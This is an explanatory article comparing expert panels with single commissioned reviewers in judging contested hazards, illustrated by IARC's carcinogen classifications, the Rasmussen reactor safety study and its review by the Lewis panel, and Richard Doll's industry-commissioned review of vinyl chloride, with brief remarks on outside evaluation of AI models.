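# Expert panels and single commissioned reviewers in judging contested hazards

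## What panels and commissioned reviewers do

People who must act on a danger, such as a minister weighing a ban on a weedkiller, a court hearing a sick worker's claim or a company about to release an AI model, often cannot judge the evidence themselves. A contested hazard is one whose existence or size informed people dispute, usually with money or policy at stake. The question generally goes to an expert panel or a commissioned reviewer. An expert panel is a group of experts who reach a joint judgement under stated rules and publish it. A commissioned reviewer is one person or small team hired or invited by a party that wants the question answered.

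Expert panels and commissioned reviewers have long judged the hazards of pesticides, industrial chemicals and nuclear power. Both are newer to AI, where outside scrutiny is usually a commissioned review because developers mostly invite outside organisations to test their models or read their safety claims. In the older fields, a panel and a commissioned reviewer have sometimes judged the same hazard, which allows some comparison of their results.

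### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm at a given exposure or in a given use.

In July 2023, the press release *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (IARC and JECFA, 2023) announced two verdicts on aspartame, a sweetener used in diet drinks. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer research arm of the World Health Organization (WHO), asked whether aspartame can cause cancer at all. It answered "possibly", because limited evidence links the sweetener to a type of liver cancer. JECFA, a committee on food additives that WHO runs jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, asked how much a person can safely consume. It kept its existing limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 2,800 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult.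 A can of diet drink contains 200 or 300 milligrams, so an adult of that weight who consumed no aspartame from other foods would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit.

IARC's finding that the substance possibly causes cancer and JECFA's finding that it is safe can both be true, because IARC's does not specify a dose and JECFA's is mostly about dose. The two bodies judged the human studies similarly, with IARC calling the evidence limited and JECFA calling it unconvincing.

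IARC leaves dose out of the verdicts it publishes in its Monographs. In the Preamble to the series, IARC (2019) explains that it identifies hazards even where the risk looks low, because a low exposure may reach many people and because exposure levels in many populations are undocumented. Until 2019 the series title referred to the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks", which blurred the distinction between hazard and risk. IARC then changed the word to "hazards".

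This does not resolve every disagreement. If two reviewers consider the same question, examine much the same studies and reach opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong or overconfident.

### IARC and its four groups

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes a panel, called a working group, for each volume of its Monographs to classify possible causes of cancer. Most are chemicals, but they also include viruses, drugs, radiation and occupations. The members separately grade studies of cancer in people, experiments on animals, and mechanistic evidence, which concerns what the agent does inside cells and tissues.

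Human evidence is graded "sufficient" when studies show a positive association and the members can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding is the influence of a third factor, as when workers who handle a chemical also smoke more than other people. Human evidence is graded "limited" when a causal interpretation is credible but the members cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence. The combination of grades largely determines the classification. The counts below come from ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026), a trade page that relays IARC's list.

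| Group | Meaning | What usually puts an agent there | Agents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence of cancer in people | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence. One must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Generally only one of those three | 329 |
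| 3 | Not classifiable | Everything else, often for want of good studies | 498 |

IARC (2025) lists tobacco smoking, asbestos and vinyl chloride (a raw material of plastics) in Group 1. Group 2A includes red meat, night-shift work and the weedkiller glyphosate (Rhein-Zeitung, *Expertengruppe*, December 2026). The groups do not rank agents by danger, and two agents in Group 1 can differ enormously in how much cancer they cause. The terms "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical value.

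The choice between 2B and 2A can depend on whether any of the evidence comes from humans. In June 2026 a working group assessed three phthalates, chemicals that soften PVC. IARC (2026) reported that for two of them, the group found sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence, but judged the studies of cancer in people inadequate. The group classified both as 2B, presumably because the mechanistic findings did not come from exposed people or human cells.

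Group 3 is the most misunderstood category because people take it to mean that a substance is safe. IARC put the weedkiller atrazine in Group 3 in 1999. In late 2025, a working group of 22 experts moved it to Group 2A, according to Common Dreams' *A Month After Trump Doubles Down on Atrazine*.

### How a panel reaches a verdict

IARC's procedure is unusually well documented, and the working group on cannabis smoking followed it in 2026. IARC chooses which agents to evaluate, normally from a list that an advisory group recommends about every five years. The advisory group draws its list from nominations by scientists, government agencies and members of the public.

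IARC also picks the members. Under its timetable for the cannabis meeting, the call for experts closed in December 2025, about eleven months before the meeting began. Most members of a working group have published research on the agent or on cancer, and IARC finds most of them by searching the literature. Every candidate declares financial interests, employment, research funding and public positions on the subject. About two months before the meeting, IARC posts the names with a summary of these declarations so that outsiders can report anything a member left out.

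IARC may admit an expert who has a conflict of interest as an "invited specialist" if it needs their knowledge. Invited specialists join the discussion and may help to describe exposure, but they have no part in the verdict. The cannabis meeting had one, according to Europa Press' *La OMS considera que fumar cannabis es probablemente cancerígeno*. Observers may also attend but do no drafting, and IARC tries to balance the camps they come from.

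Panel members read published studies, papers that journals have accepted, and public documents such as government reports and doctoral theses. They consider a pesticide or drug maker's unpublished studies only if the maker releases them publicly, in enough detail for the panel to assess their quality and check for selective reporting. Members write drafts before the meeting and have them reviewed by colleagues who did not work on them. Someone unconnected with a study leads the discussion of it.

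The meeting lasts about eight days. Subgroups on exposure, human cancer, animal cancer and mechanisms finalize their own texts and propose grades. The whole panel then reviews everything and agrees on a classification by consensus, which means broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The chair may poll the members if agreement is in doubt, and the volume may describe a minority reading and how much support it had. IARC never releases the drafts.

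An IARC panel classified cannabis smoking as Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". The panel's 20 experts, from 10 countries, relied on limited evidence of testicular cancer in users and strong evidence that the smoke causes biological changes associated with cancer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smoking weed is 'probably carcinogenic' to humans, WHO research agency says*. IARC announced the result on 4 December 2026, with a summary in *The Lancet Oncology*, and expected to publish the full review 12 to 16 months later.

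### How a commissioned review works

Commissioned reviews follow no standard procedure. Typically the client writes the question, chooses the reviewer, agrees a fee and a deadline, and supplies documents or leaves the reviewer to find them. The reviewer reads the documents, assesses them alone or with a few colleagues, and sends the client a draft. The client may then correct facts or ask the reviewer to redact confidential passages, and many contracts also let the client decide whether to publish the review. All these terms are negotiable, so two commissioned reviews can have little in common beyond having few authors.

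New Zealand's 2016 review of glyphosate is a clear example of a commissioned review. IARC had placed glyphosate in Group 2A the year before. New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority did not accept the finding and asked Wayne Temple, a toxicologist and former director of the National Poisons Centre, to review the evidence. A colleague from the centre contributed, and toxicologists at the Ministry for Primary Industries peer-reviewed the work. Temple concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, and the authority announced his conclusion in *EPA report concludes glyphosate an unlikely carcinogen* (2016). The distinction between hazard and risk cannot explain the disagreement because, as New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) pointed out, Temple's review had the same aim as IARC's.

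That case is already mixed, since people tend to associate single reviewers with industry and here a government agency hired the reviewer. The reverse also occurs, as a company can pay a consultancy to assemble a panel. A regulator may also send a panel's finding to a single office for a second look. Australia's pesticide regulator, APVMA, did so when it asked the government's Office of Chemical Safety to assess IARC's glyphosate volume and what it meant for products on sale in Australia. The number of reviewers and the identity of the sponsor vary separately, and readers can learn at most whether there was one reviewer or several from a label such as "expert panel" or "independent review".

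### Authority, evidential basis and independence

The authority of a verdict is the weight that courts, regulators and the public give it. It may differ a good deal from how well the evidence supports the verdict. When IARC announced its finding on cannabis, US-listed shares of four cannabis companies fell 1% to 7%, according to The Jerusalem Post, although IARC had not estimated how likely a smoker is to get cancer. Temple's review had another kind of authority, because he wrote it for the agency that applies New Zealand's law on hazardous substances.

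The evidential basis is the studies, data and internal material that a reviewer examined. An independent reviewer does not necessarily have more evidence. A panel with no stake in the outcome has little to work from if the important data are in company files that it cannot see, while a consultant paid by that company may have read all of them.

A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias a reviewer's judgement, whether or not it does. Such stakes occur on every side. One of the 17 scientists on IARC's glyphosate panel was later an author of *Carcinogenicity of glyphosate*, a critique of the New Zealand review. That does not make the critique wrong, but its readers should know it. The word "independent" is too vague to be useful by itself. It is more useful to ask who appoints the reviewers, who pays, who controls access to the evidence, and who controls publication.

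Whoever picks a panel can tilt it without paying anybody. When IARC revised its rules, the American Chemistry Council, the trade body of US chemical makers, urged it to consider qualified people "from all sectors" for its working groups, subject to strict rules on conflicts of interest (ACC 2018). The council's members had an obvious interest in the change.

Publicly funded panels also depend on their funders. Contributions from participating states are IARC's largest source of funds, followed by voluntary contributions and grants. Together they financed 91% of its activities in 2025, according to IARC's *Annual Financial Report Year 2025*. IARC (2023) named three funders of the Monographs: the European Commission's employment directorate and two institutes within the US National Institutes of Health. According to a March 2026 excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International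 Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026), the National Institutes of Health was cutting ties with IARC but had not announced this publicly. The excerpt linked the move to the US withdrawal from WHO, not to any particular verdict. If it is accurate, the Monographs programme could lose two of those three funders for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

IARC's rule about public evidence prevents interested parties from showing the panel some files from a private collection and withholding others, but it also means that the panel never sees what stays private. A commissioned reviewer often depends on the client for documents. IARC publishes its own volumes, with the participants' names and relevant interests, whereas a client may have a contractual right to edit, delay or shelve a review. A reviewer may do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, an AI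 evaluator who takes no fee can still need the developer's permission both to see the model and to publish the findings.

### The case for each format

A panel has more expertise than any one of its members. Classifying cannabis smoking, for example, required judging both epidemiological studies of testicular cancer and experiments on what smoke does to cells, and few people are expert in both. Members also catch one another's mistakes. IARC does not let members lead the discussion of their own studies, a rule that cannot be applied to a review with one author. When members err independently, some of their errors cancel, but errors they share because they rely on the same data, training or interests do not.

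A single reviewer can start next week. The cannabis panel took about a year from the end of recruitment to a published summary, and a decision about a product already on sale, or an AI model due for release, may be needed sooner. A single reviewer is also personally accountable for the result, as Temple is for his conclusion. An IARC volume is the joint work of the whole working group and has no individually authored sections, so critics cannot hold any one author responsible for a particular paragraph. One person's reasoning is more likely to be consistent, since a group that votes on each step can reach a combination of conclusions that none of its members believes.

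The strongest practical argument for using a single reviewer is probably access. A company that would never show its files to twenty scientists and a group of observers may show them to one person who signs a confidentiality agreement. For a pesticide, this can add unpublished studies to a large public literature. For an unreleased AI model, almost all the evidence may be inside the company, and the reviewer may be the only outsider who sees any of it. Everyone else then has to trust the reviewer's account of the files, which the company may limit.

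## Reactor accidents: the Rasmussen study and the panel that reviewed it

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began a study of how often a nuclear power plant might have a disastrous accident and how much harm one would do. A new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the study that October. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is also known by its report number, WASH-1400, and as the Rasmussen report, after its director. In 1977 the NRC appointed a panel of seven experts to review the study and judge how far its estimates should be trusted.

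Core melts, in which a reactor's uranium fuel overheats and melts, mattered most because only melting fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity. American power reactors of the usual water-cooled type had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt, so nobody could estimate the rate by counting past melts. That record makes a rate of one melt every 20 reactor-years very unlikely, but it cannot distinguish one every 1,000 reactor-years from one every million. AI developers face the same difficulty when their risk reports deal with harms that have not yet happened.

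### The AEC and its study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated nuclear power and promoted it. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, the AEC hoped to persuade people that a reactor accident was improbable, but before the late 1960s engineers had neither enough data nor an agreed method for showing this. The best-known earlier figures came from Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated in 1957 that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC polled experts, put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

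Congress also had to decide whether to extend or change the Price-Anderson Act, which provided for government compensation after a reactor accident. In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told Congress that an "in-house study" would inform the agency's advice on the law. Hendrie (1979), by then chairman of the NRC, sent Congress an account of the study's origin.

Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study as an AEC consultant. It carries his name, but 60 people worked on it over three years, putting in 70 person-years of work at a cost of about $4 million. Saul Levine, an AEC employee, ran it from day to day. About ten of the participants worked for the AEC. The others came from national laboratories, universities and companies such as Boeing, and most of them worked at AEC headquarters. The team reported to the AEC's commissioners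 and said it took no direction from them beyond a general charter. The study was therefore a single commissioned study by a large staff, and its sponsor chose the director and had an interest in a reassuring answer.

### Event trees and fault trees

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a plant needs cooling even when it is shut down. Plants have several backup cooling systems, and a core melt normally requires more than one of them to fail. Rasmussen's team had no data on complete accidents of this kind, but it had data on pumps, pipes, valves and human mistakes. It combined these data into estimates for complete accidents using two kinds of diagram that the aerospace industry and the military had developed.

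An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows it forward in time. At each safety system the tree splits into two branches, one where the system works and one where it fails. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initial failure multiplied by the probability of every branch along the route.

A fault tree supplies the probabilities for those branches. It works backward from an unwanted result, such as no emergency water reaching the core, to everything that could cause it. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an "and" gate joins causes that have to occur together. The analysis continues down to component failures and human errors whose rates engineers can estimate.

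Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent or the analyst adjusts for the connection between them. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose both pumps draw power from the same supply, which fails once in 1,000 attempts and accounts for a tenth of each pump's failures. Each pump still fails once in 100 attempts, but both fail together about once in 925, roughly eleven times as often as simple multiplication suggests. With a third pump on the same supply, multiplication would give one in a million, but the true figure would still be close to 1 in 1,000.

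Engineers call this a common cause failure. Rasmussen's team considered it the most uncertain part of the study, because the number of possible interactions in a reactor is enormous. The team believed it had ruled out the vast majority as insignificant and examined the rest in enough detail.

### The estimate and the executive summary

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 of a melt each year. The team said the per-reactor estimate could be off by a factor of five in either direction, giving a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. It also concluded that a melt would most likely kill nobody, because the plant's structures and the ground beneath would trap most of the radioactivity.

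The executive summary compared these results with other dangers. An American's yearly chance of dying was 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from reactor accidents. The yearly chance that any of the 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people was 1 in a million, which the summary equated with the chance of a meteorite killing that many in a US population center.

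These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. A footnote explained this, but the graphs simply read "Fatalities". The omission is large by the study's own figures. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause fewer than ten early deaths, but also up to 170 cancers a year, or several thousand in total, mostly over the next few decades. The summary gave the cancer figure on a later page, beside the 17,000 cancers that would normally occur each year in the same population.

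The team said it was not judging whether the risks were acceptable. The NRC was less restrained in its press release, where it repeated the comparisons and called the report "soundly based and impressive".

### The Lewis panel

The team had circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment. In a review now held by the NRC, the agency's own regulatory staff called the draft a breakthrough but thought it generally made accidents look too likely. Outside critics thought it made them look too unlikely, and after the final report appeared they complained about how their comments had been handled. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially over the executive summary.

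The NRC responded by setting up the Risk Assessment Review Group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It asked the group to clarify what the study had and had not achieved, assess outside reviewers' comments and the replies to them, examine the state of the method, and advise whether regulators should use it. The other six members came from Princeton, Caltech, two national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body. Some had criticized the study, some had defended it and some had never been involved.

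The panel had conflicts of interest too. Walter Loewenstein worked for EPRI. Robert Budnitz became deputy director of the NRC's research office in August 1978, a month before the panel reported to the NRC. But Lewis wrote in his covering letter that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group, and its findings were unwelcome to the NRC, which had praised the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed event trees and fault trees and urged the NRC to use them more. They regarded the trees as an application of logic, which could not be fundamentally flawed in itself. The difficulties came from the data and assumptions analysts used. The panel could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that a factor of five understated the uncertainty. It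 offered no replacement figure, saying it had too little time to produce one.

The clearest example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. The calculation implies that a single rod fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 disables all three, the probability is one in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion. An ordinary average of the bounds is about one in 2 million, roughly 500 times higher. The panel saw no reason to prefer the team's choice and wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

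The effect on the whole shutdown system was much smaller. Operators of a US-designed reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system inoperable during a test. The panel used that case to estimate a failure probability four to five times the study's. That is a serious error, though within the study's stated factor of five.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 was an example of a common-cause failure. It disabled several supposedly independent systems, partly because the plant had broken the rules on keeping their cables apart. Rasmussen's team later calculated that the fire had a 1 in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. The calculation treated the failure of the last four pressure-relief valves, after five and a half hours, as if it could have happened at any moment, but the valves stopped working because their shared air supply ran out. The panel pointed out that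 the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

The panel had other reasons for thinking the error range too narrow. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. In reply to critics, the team had shown 50 cases in which its method predicted failure rates to within a factor of four, but these were simple devices such as meters and switches, so they were weak evidence that the method could predict how often several safety systems would fail together. The panel was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

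Some errors made the risk look higher than it was. The team had adopted cautious assumptions from nuclear regulation, and one smoothing procedure artificially raised the estimate. The panel could not determine whether all the errors together made the estimate too high or too low. Lewis said in a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty had been understated, so the two men may have disagreed less than the dispute suggested.

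In footnotes, panel member Frank von Hippel of Princeton doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. The other members were divided over whether important accident sequences were still missing from the study.

Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the presentation. They called the executive summary a poor description of the report, written in a soothing tone for the public. Reviewers had repeatedly asked the study team to label the graphs "early fatalities", but it had not. The full report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and even the panel members struggled to trace calculations through it. A large staff had produced far more analysis than one expert could, but outsiders could not readily check it.

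### The NRC's response

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the panel's findings. In a policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It also conceded that the outside review of the study had been inadequate. It told its staff to send the panel's report to every known recipient of the study and to hand out no more copies of the study without the report.

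The NRC still supported wider use of the study's method, particularly for comparing designs or ranking accident sequences, where an error that affects all the items compared equally matters less. But it barred staff from using the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff who compared nuclear risks with other risks also had to mention that estimates far below the level set by experience are hard to trust. Von Hippel had made this point on the panel, where it was a minority view.

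### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Inspections in the 1980s showed that much of the core had melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

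Supporters of the study could rightly say that it had pointed to accidents like Three Mile Island. It had identified transients (disturbances that require a shutdown), small losses of coolant, and human error as major sources of risk, and the accident involved all three. Lewis and colleagues had drawn attention to this finding six months before the accident and complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect it. The accident also supported the study's claim that a core melt need not be a public catastrophe.

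The study had identified the class of accidents to which Three Mile Island belonged, but it had not predicted that particular accident. Neither of the two plants it analyzed had the same manufacturer's design as Three Mile Island. Its ranking of dangers held up better than its probabilities, roughly as the panel had predicted.

One accident gives some evidence about a probability, but not much. The panel's report cites 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience with water-cooled reactors. Over that period, the study's central estimate implies about a 3% chance of at least one core melt, and the top of its range implies about 15%. A melt as early as the one at Three Mile Island therefore fits the panel's view that the range was too narrow better than it fits EPRI's position, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, that the study's results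 were most likely pessimistic. The accident is an imperfect test of the estimates, because Rasmussen's team mainly had in mind a melt that continued until the containment failed, and operators at Three Mile Island restored cooling before that happened.

The panel did less well on human behavior. It thought the study had quite likely underestimated how much operators would help in an accident, and it expressed high regard for them. Browns Ferry, where the staff had saved the reactor by improvising, probably encouraged this view. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators turned a manageable fault into a core melt. The panel had warned that the study might have missed important human errors, but it admitted that none of its seven members had professional expertise in the subject, a gap that more physicists and engineers would not have filled.

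The accident revived interest in the study, which NRC says was "rescued by a major reactor accident". NRC also says the method that Rasmussen's team pioneered now plays a major role in US reactor regulation. The agency also changed how it reviewed such work. It reports that it published a draft of the study's successor in 1987, then substantially revised both the analysis and the report after experts and the public commented. Two more groups then reviewed the second version, including a committee of American and foreign specialists that NRC set up in June 1989.

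## Vinyl chloride: Richard Doll's review and the IARC working groups

The Lewis panel reviewed a commissioned study. With vinyl chloride, IARC working groups and a commissioned reviewer, Richard Doll, each assessed the evidence on cancer in factory workers. They disagreed about most of the cancers. Epidemiologists have since followed the workers long enough to show who was closer to the truth.

### Two IARC reviews and a commission

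Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and packaging. In the 1940s and 1950s workers often breathed it at roughly 1,000 parts per million or more, judging by the industry estimates in IARC's *Vinyl Chloride*, the agency's fourth review of the chemical. In 1970 and 1971 the Italian researcher P. L. Viola reported tumours in rats that had inhaled it. In 1974 doctors described three workers at a B.F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, with angiosarcoma of the liver, a very rare cancer. The US government cut the workplace limit from 500 parts per million to 1 the following year.

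The manufacturers had already damaged their credibility. According to the historians Markowitz and Rosner, the companies learned in late 1972 that vinyl chloride caused cancer in animals at half the legal limit for workers, but did not mention this when they met government officials the next summer.

In a volume published in 1979, IARC's 1978 working group named four targets of vinyl chloride in humans: the liver, the brain, the lung, and the lymphatic and blood-forming tissues. A second group kept the list in 1987 and also named hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common form of liver cancer, alongside angiosarcoma.

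Between IARC's 1979 volume and its 1987 review, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) asked Sir Richard Doll to assess the evidence. Doll, an Oxford epidemiologist, had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, and few people in his field had more authority. He published his review in a Scandinavian journal of occupational health in April 1988. Three months later he testified about its origins as a witness for the defendants in an Ohio lawsuit over two workers' deaths. The transcript, *Deposition upon oral examination of Professor Sir Richard Doll* (1988), dates the request to about 1984 and the work to 1986.

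### The standardised mortality ratio

Recognizing an excess of angiosarcoma of the liver takes little statistical analysis because the disease is so rare. Doll put its normal frequency at one case per 10 million people a year, so two or three cases among 200 men are extraordinary. Brain and lung cancers are much more common in the general population, so an investigator has to show that workers die of them more often than other people do.

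The usual measure is the standardised mortality ratio (SMR), which is the number of deaths from a disease in a group divided by the number expected from death rates in the general population for people of the same age and sex. Suppose researchers follow male workers for 100,000 person-years in their forties and another 100,000 in their fifties (a person-year is one person followed for one year). If brain cancer kills 5 in every 100,000 men in their forties each year, and 10 in every 100,000 in their fifties, the researchers should expect 15 deaths. If 21 workers die of it, the SMR is 21 divided by 15, or 1.4. Some authors multiply by 100 and write 140.

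An SMR of 1.4 means 40% more deaths than expected, but in this example chance alone would produce 21 or more deaths about one time in 12. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the count, runs from 0.87 to 2.14, so the workers' real risk could be slightly below normal or more than twice normal.

Factory workers also tend to be healthier than the general population because serious illness keeps some people out of factory jobs, so their SMR for all causes combined is usually below 1. Doll thought this selection had little effect on cancer, which has usually not developed when people are hired.

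### How Doll pooled the studies

Doll recalled that his brief, about three lines long, was to determine what vinyl chloride does to people and, in particular, whether it increases the risk of any cancer other than angiosarcoma of the liver. The industry sent him a list of publications, and he asked medical libraries to look for others.

Doll based his conclusions mainly on four studies covering 49 plants in the United States, Britain, Canada and Italy. They included about 2,000 deaths, more than half of them American. For each type of cancer, he compared the deaths observed across the studies with the number expected. For colon cancer, as he recalled the figures, the four main studies had 30 deaths against 43 expected, a standardized mortality ratio of 0.70. Seven weaker studies, some with too short a follow-up, had 39 deaths against 35 expected. The combined total was 69 against 78, a ratio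 of 0.88, and Doll concluded that vinyl chloride does not cause colon cancer. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it can hide a real excess at a single plant among normal results elsewhere.

Combining studies also gives wrong results if the same workers appear in two of them. Doll asked the industry whether the large American studies included the smaller ones, and accepted its assurance that they did. When he learned that researchers were updating the American and British studies, he delayed his review until he had the results.

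Three of the four main studies Doll reviewed were unpublished when he wrote. The association had commissioned the American study, so it supplied both his question and his largest body of data. IARC's current rules bar working groups from using studies that are not publicly available. If the 1987 group followed a similar rule, Doll had more evidence to work from than it did.

His most disputed omission was the fabrication industry, where workers turn finished PVC into products. An American study of 3,847 deaths among fabrication workers had found that cancer, including cancer of the large intestine, accounted for an unusually high share of deaths in both men and women. Doll read it and left it out, along with a Swedish study. He gave two reasons:

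- Fabrication workers breathed far less vinyl chloride, and he wanted to know what heavy exposure did. IARC's later measurements support him on the difference in exposure.
- The American study compared shares of deaths, and the share due to cancer rises automatically if fewer people die in accidents or of lung disease. Doll considered such a study a source of hypotheses to test.

Both are sound reasons for a review of vinyl chloride. But the two men in the Ohio case had worked in fabrication. Doll testified that the gas had not caused their cancers, one of the colon and one of a salivary gland. He argued that if heavy exposure does not cause a cancer, light exposure will not either. He conceded that fabrication workers handle other chemicals and that the excess of colon cancer needed investigation.

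### What Doll concluded

Doll accepted that heavy exposure to vinyl chloride causes angiosarcoma of the liver. He thought there might also be a small risk of lung cancer, but called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. He did not think vinyl chloride caused any other cancer in people, and he made no exception for hepatocellular carcinoma. In the deposition he added that he would like more work on the brain and the lymphatic system to confirm his negative conclusion.

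For the brain, Doll's pooled data showed 29 deaths against 19.54 expected, an SMR of 1.48. In the article he called the excess "not statistically significant" and saw nothing to suggest that work had caused it. The excess narrowly missed significance, since a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.99 to 2.13. But his conclusion about work was too strong. The figures were compatible with a doubling of the risk as well as with no effect, and an excess of nearly half in an organ that IARC had already named was some reason for suspicion.

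In the Ohio case, Doll recalculated another researcher's probability as nearly 6% rather than 4%, which put it above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, but he called the difference scientifically trivial. He was also more tentative about brain cancer under oath than in print.

### Who paid, and who knew

Doll's article did not mention that the association had asked for the review or had given anything in return. At his deposition that July, the opposing lawyer asked whether the association had commissioned it. Doll replied that he had worked in an honorary capacity, on the understanding that the association would contribute to a charity he chose. He was unsure of the amount and suggested 10,000 or perhaps 7,000, but the currency is unclear from the transcript. He did not name the charity in that exchange.

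Doll gave the remaining details in another deposition in January 2000, again testifying for the defendants, in a Louisiana case brought by a worker dying of brain cancer. He said that the association had given £12,000 (then about $21,000) and that the money had gone to Green College, Oxford. He had been the college's first head. The earlier deposition had put the payment on record three months after publication, but in a court transcript that few of the journal's readers would see.

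Doll said in his defence that he took no money for himself and kept control of the review. He had agreed to write it only if he could publish exactly what he thought. He showed a draft to a colleague in the industry, who pointed out two unclear passages. By his account, the association requested no changes to the finished text. The journal sent the article to referees. His defenders can add that authors in 1988 did not routinely declare such arrangements.

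The condition about publication was a real protection, more than many commissioned reviewers have had. But giving the fee away did not remove the conflict of interest, because Doll had a stake in the college that received it. He could have disclosed the arrangement in one sentence of the article.

### How the US Environmental Protection Agency used the review

In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its assessment of vinyl chloride, an assessment that regulators in many places use to set pollution limits. In its draft of May 1999, the agency had described the evidence on cancers of the brain, lung and lymphatic system as suggestive, and had tripled the estimated risk to allow for cancers outside the liver. Chemical manufacturers asked the agency to remove the description and the tripling, and it removed both. The agency cited Doll's judgement that the evidence for cancers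 in other organs was weak, and also argued that limits strict enough to prevent liver cancer would prevent other cancers too.

EPA's final estimate was that breathing one microgram of vinyl chloride per cubic metre of air for a lifetime would cause 8.8 extra cancers per million people, down from its previous figure of 84. In 2005, two scientists from environmental organisations and an independent consultant attacked the assessment. They accused Doll of playing down the excess of brain cancer and EPA of giving the industry too much influence. They pointed out that at least 7 of the 19 outside experts who reviewed the assessment for EPA were industry employees or consultants, and that none came from a union or public interest group. Using many reviewers therefore did not keep out the interests that worried Doll's critics. The critics also declared a stake of their own, as two of them worked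 for organisations that campaign for strict limits on toxic chemicals.

Most of the tenfold drop in EPA's estimate came from a new model of how the body processes vinyl chloride, not from Doll's influence. If EPA had kept the factor of three, its estimate would have been about 26 per million, still less than a third of the old one.

### The later cohorts

Two large studies now provide most of the evidence. The North American study, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association originally sponsored, covers about 10,000 men at 37 plants. The European study first appeared in 1991, and its 2001 update covers 12,700 men at 19 factories in Italy, Norway, Sweden and Britain.

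A 1991 update of the North American study appeared to prove Doll wrong. Wong and colleagues counted 23 deaths from cancer of the brain and nervous system against 12.76 expected (SMR 1.80, interval 1.14 to 2.71) and wrote that the update confirmed the excess. Two years later, Wong and one co-author withdrew that interpretation, saying that vinyl chloride was probably not responsible. One explanation for the excess was that doctors diagnose brain cancer more reliably in industrial workers than in the general population.

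The Houston Chronicle reported in 1998, based on internal documents, that Wong had published without the association's permission and that its members had spent months trying to persuade him to recant. Wong denied that anyone had pressured him. Whether or not he was pressured, the episode shows the value of Doll's condition about publication.

By the next update, in 2000, the North American study had 36 brain cancer deaths and an SMR of 1.42, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.97. The European researchers found no excess, with 24 deaths and an SMR of 0.93 (interval 0.60 to 1.39).

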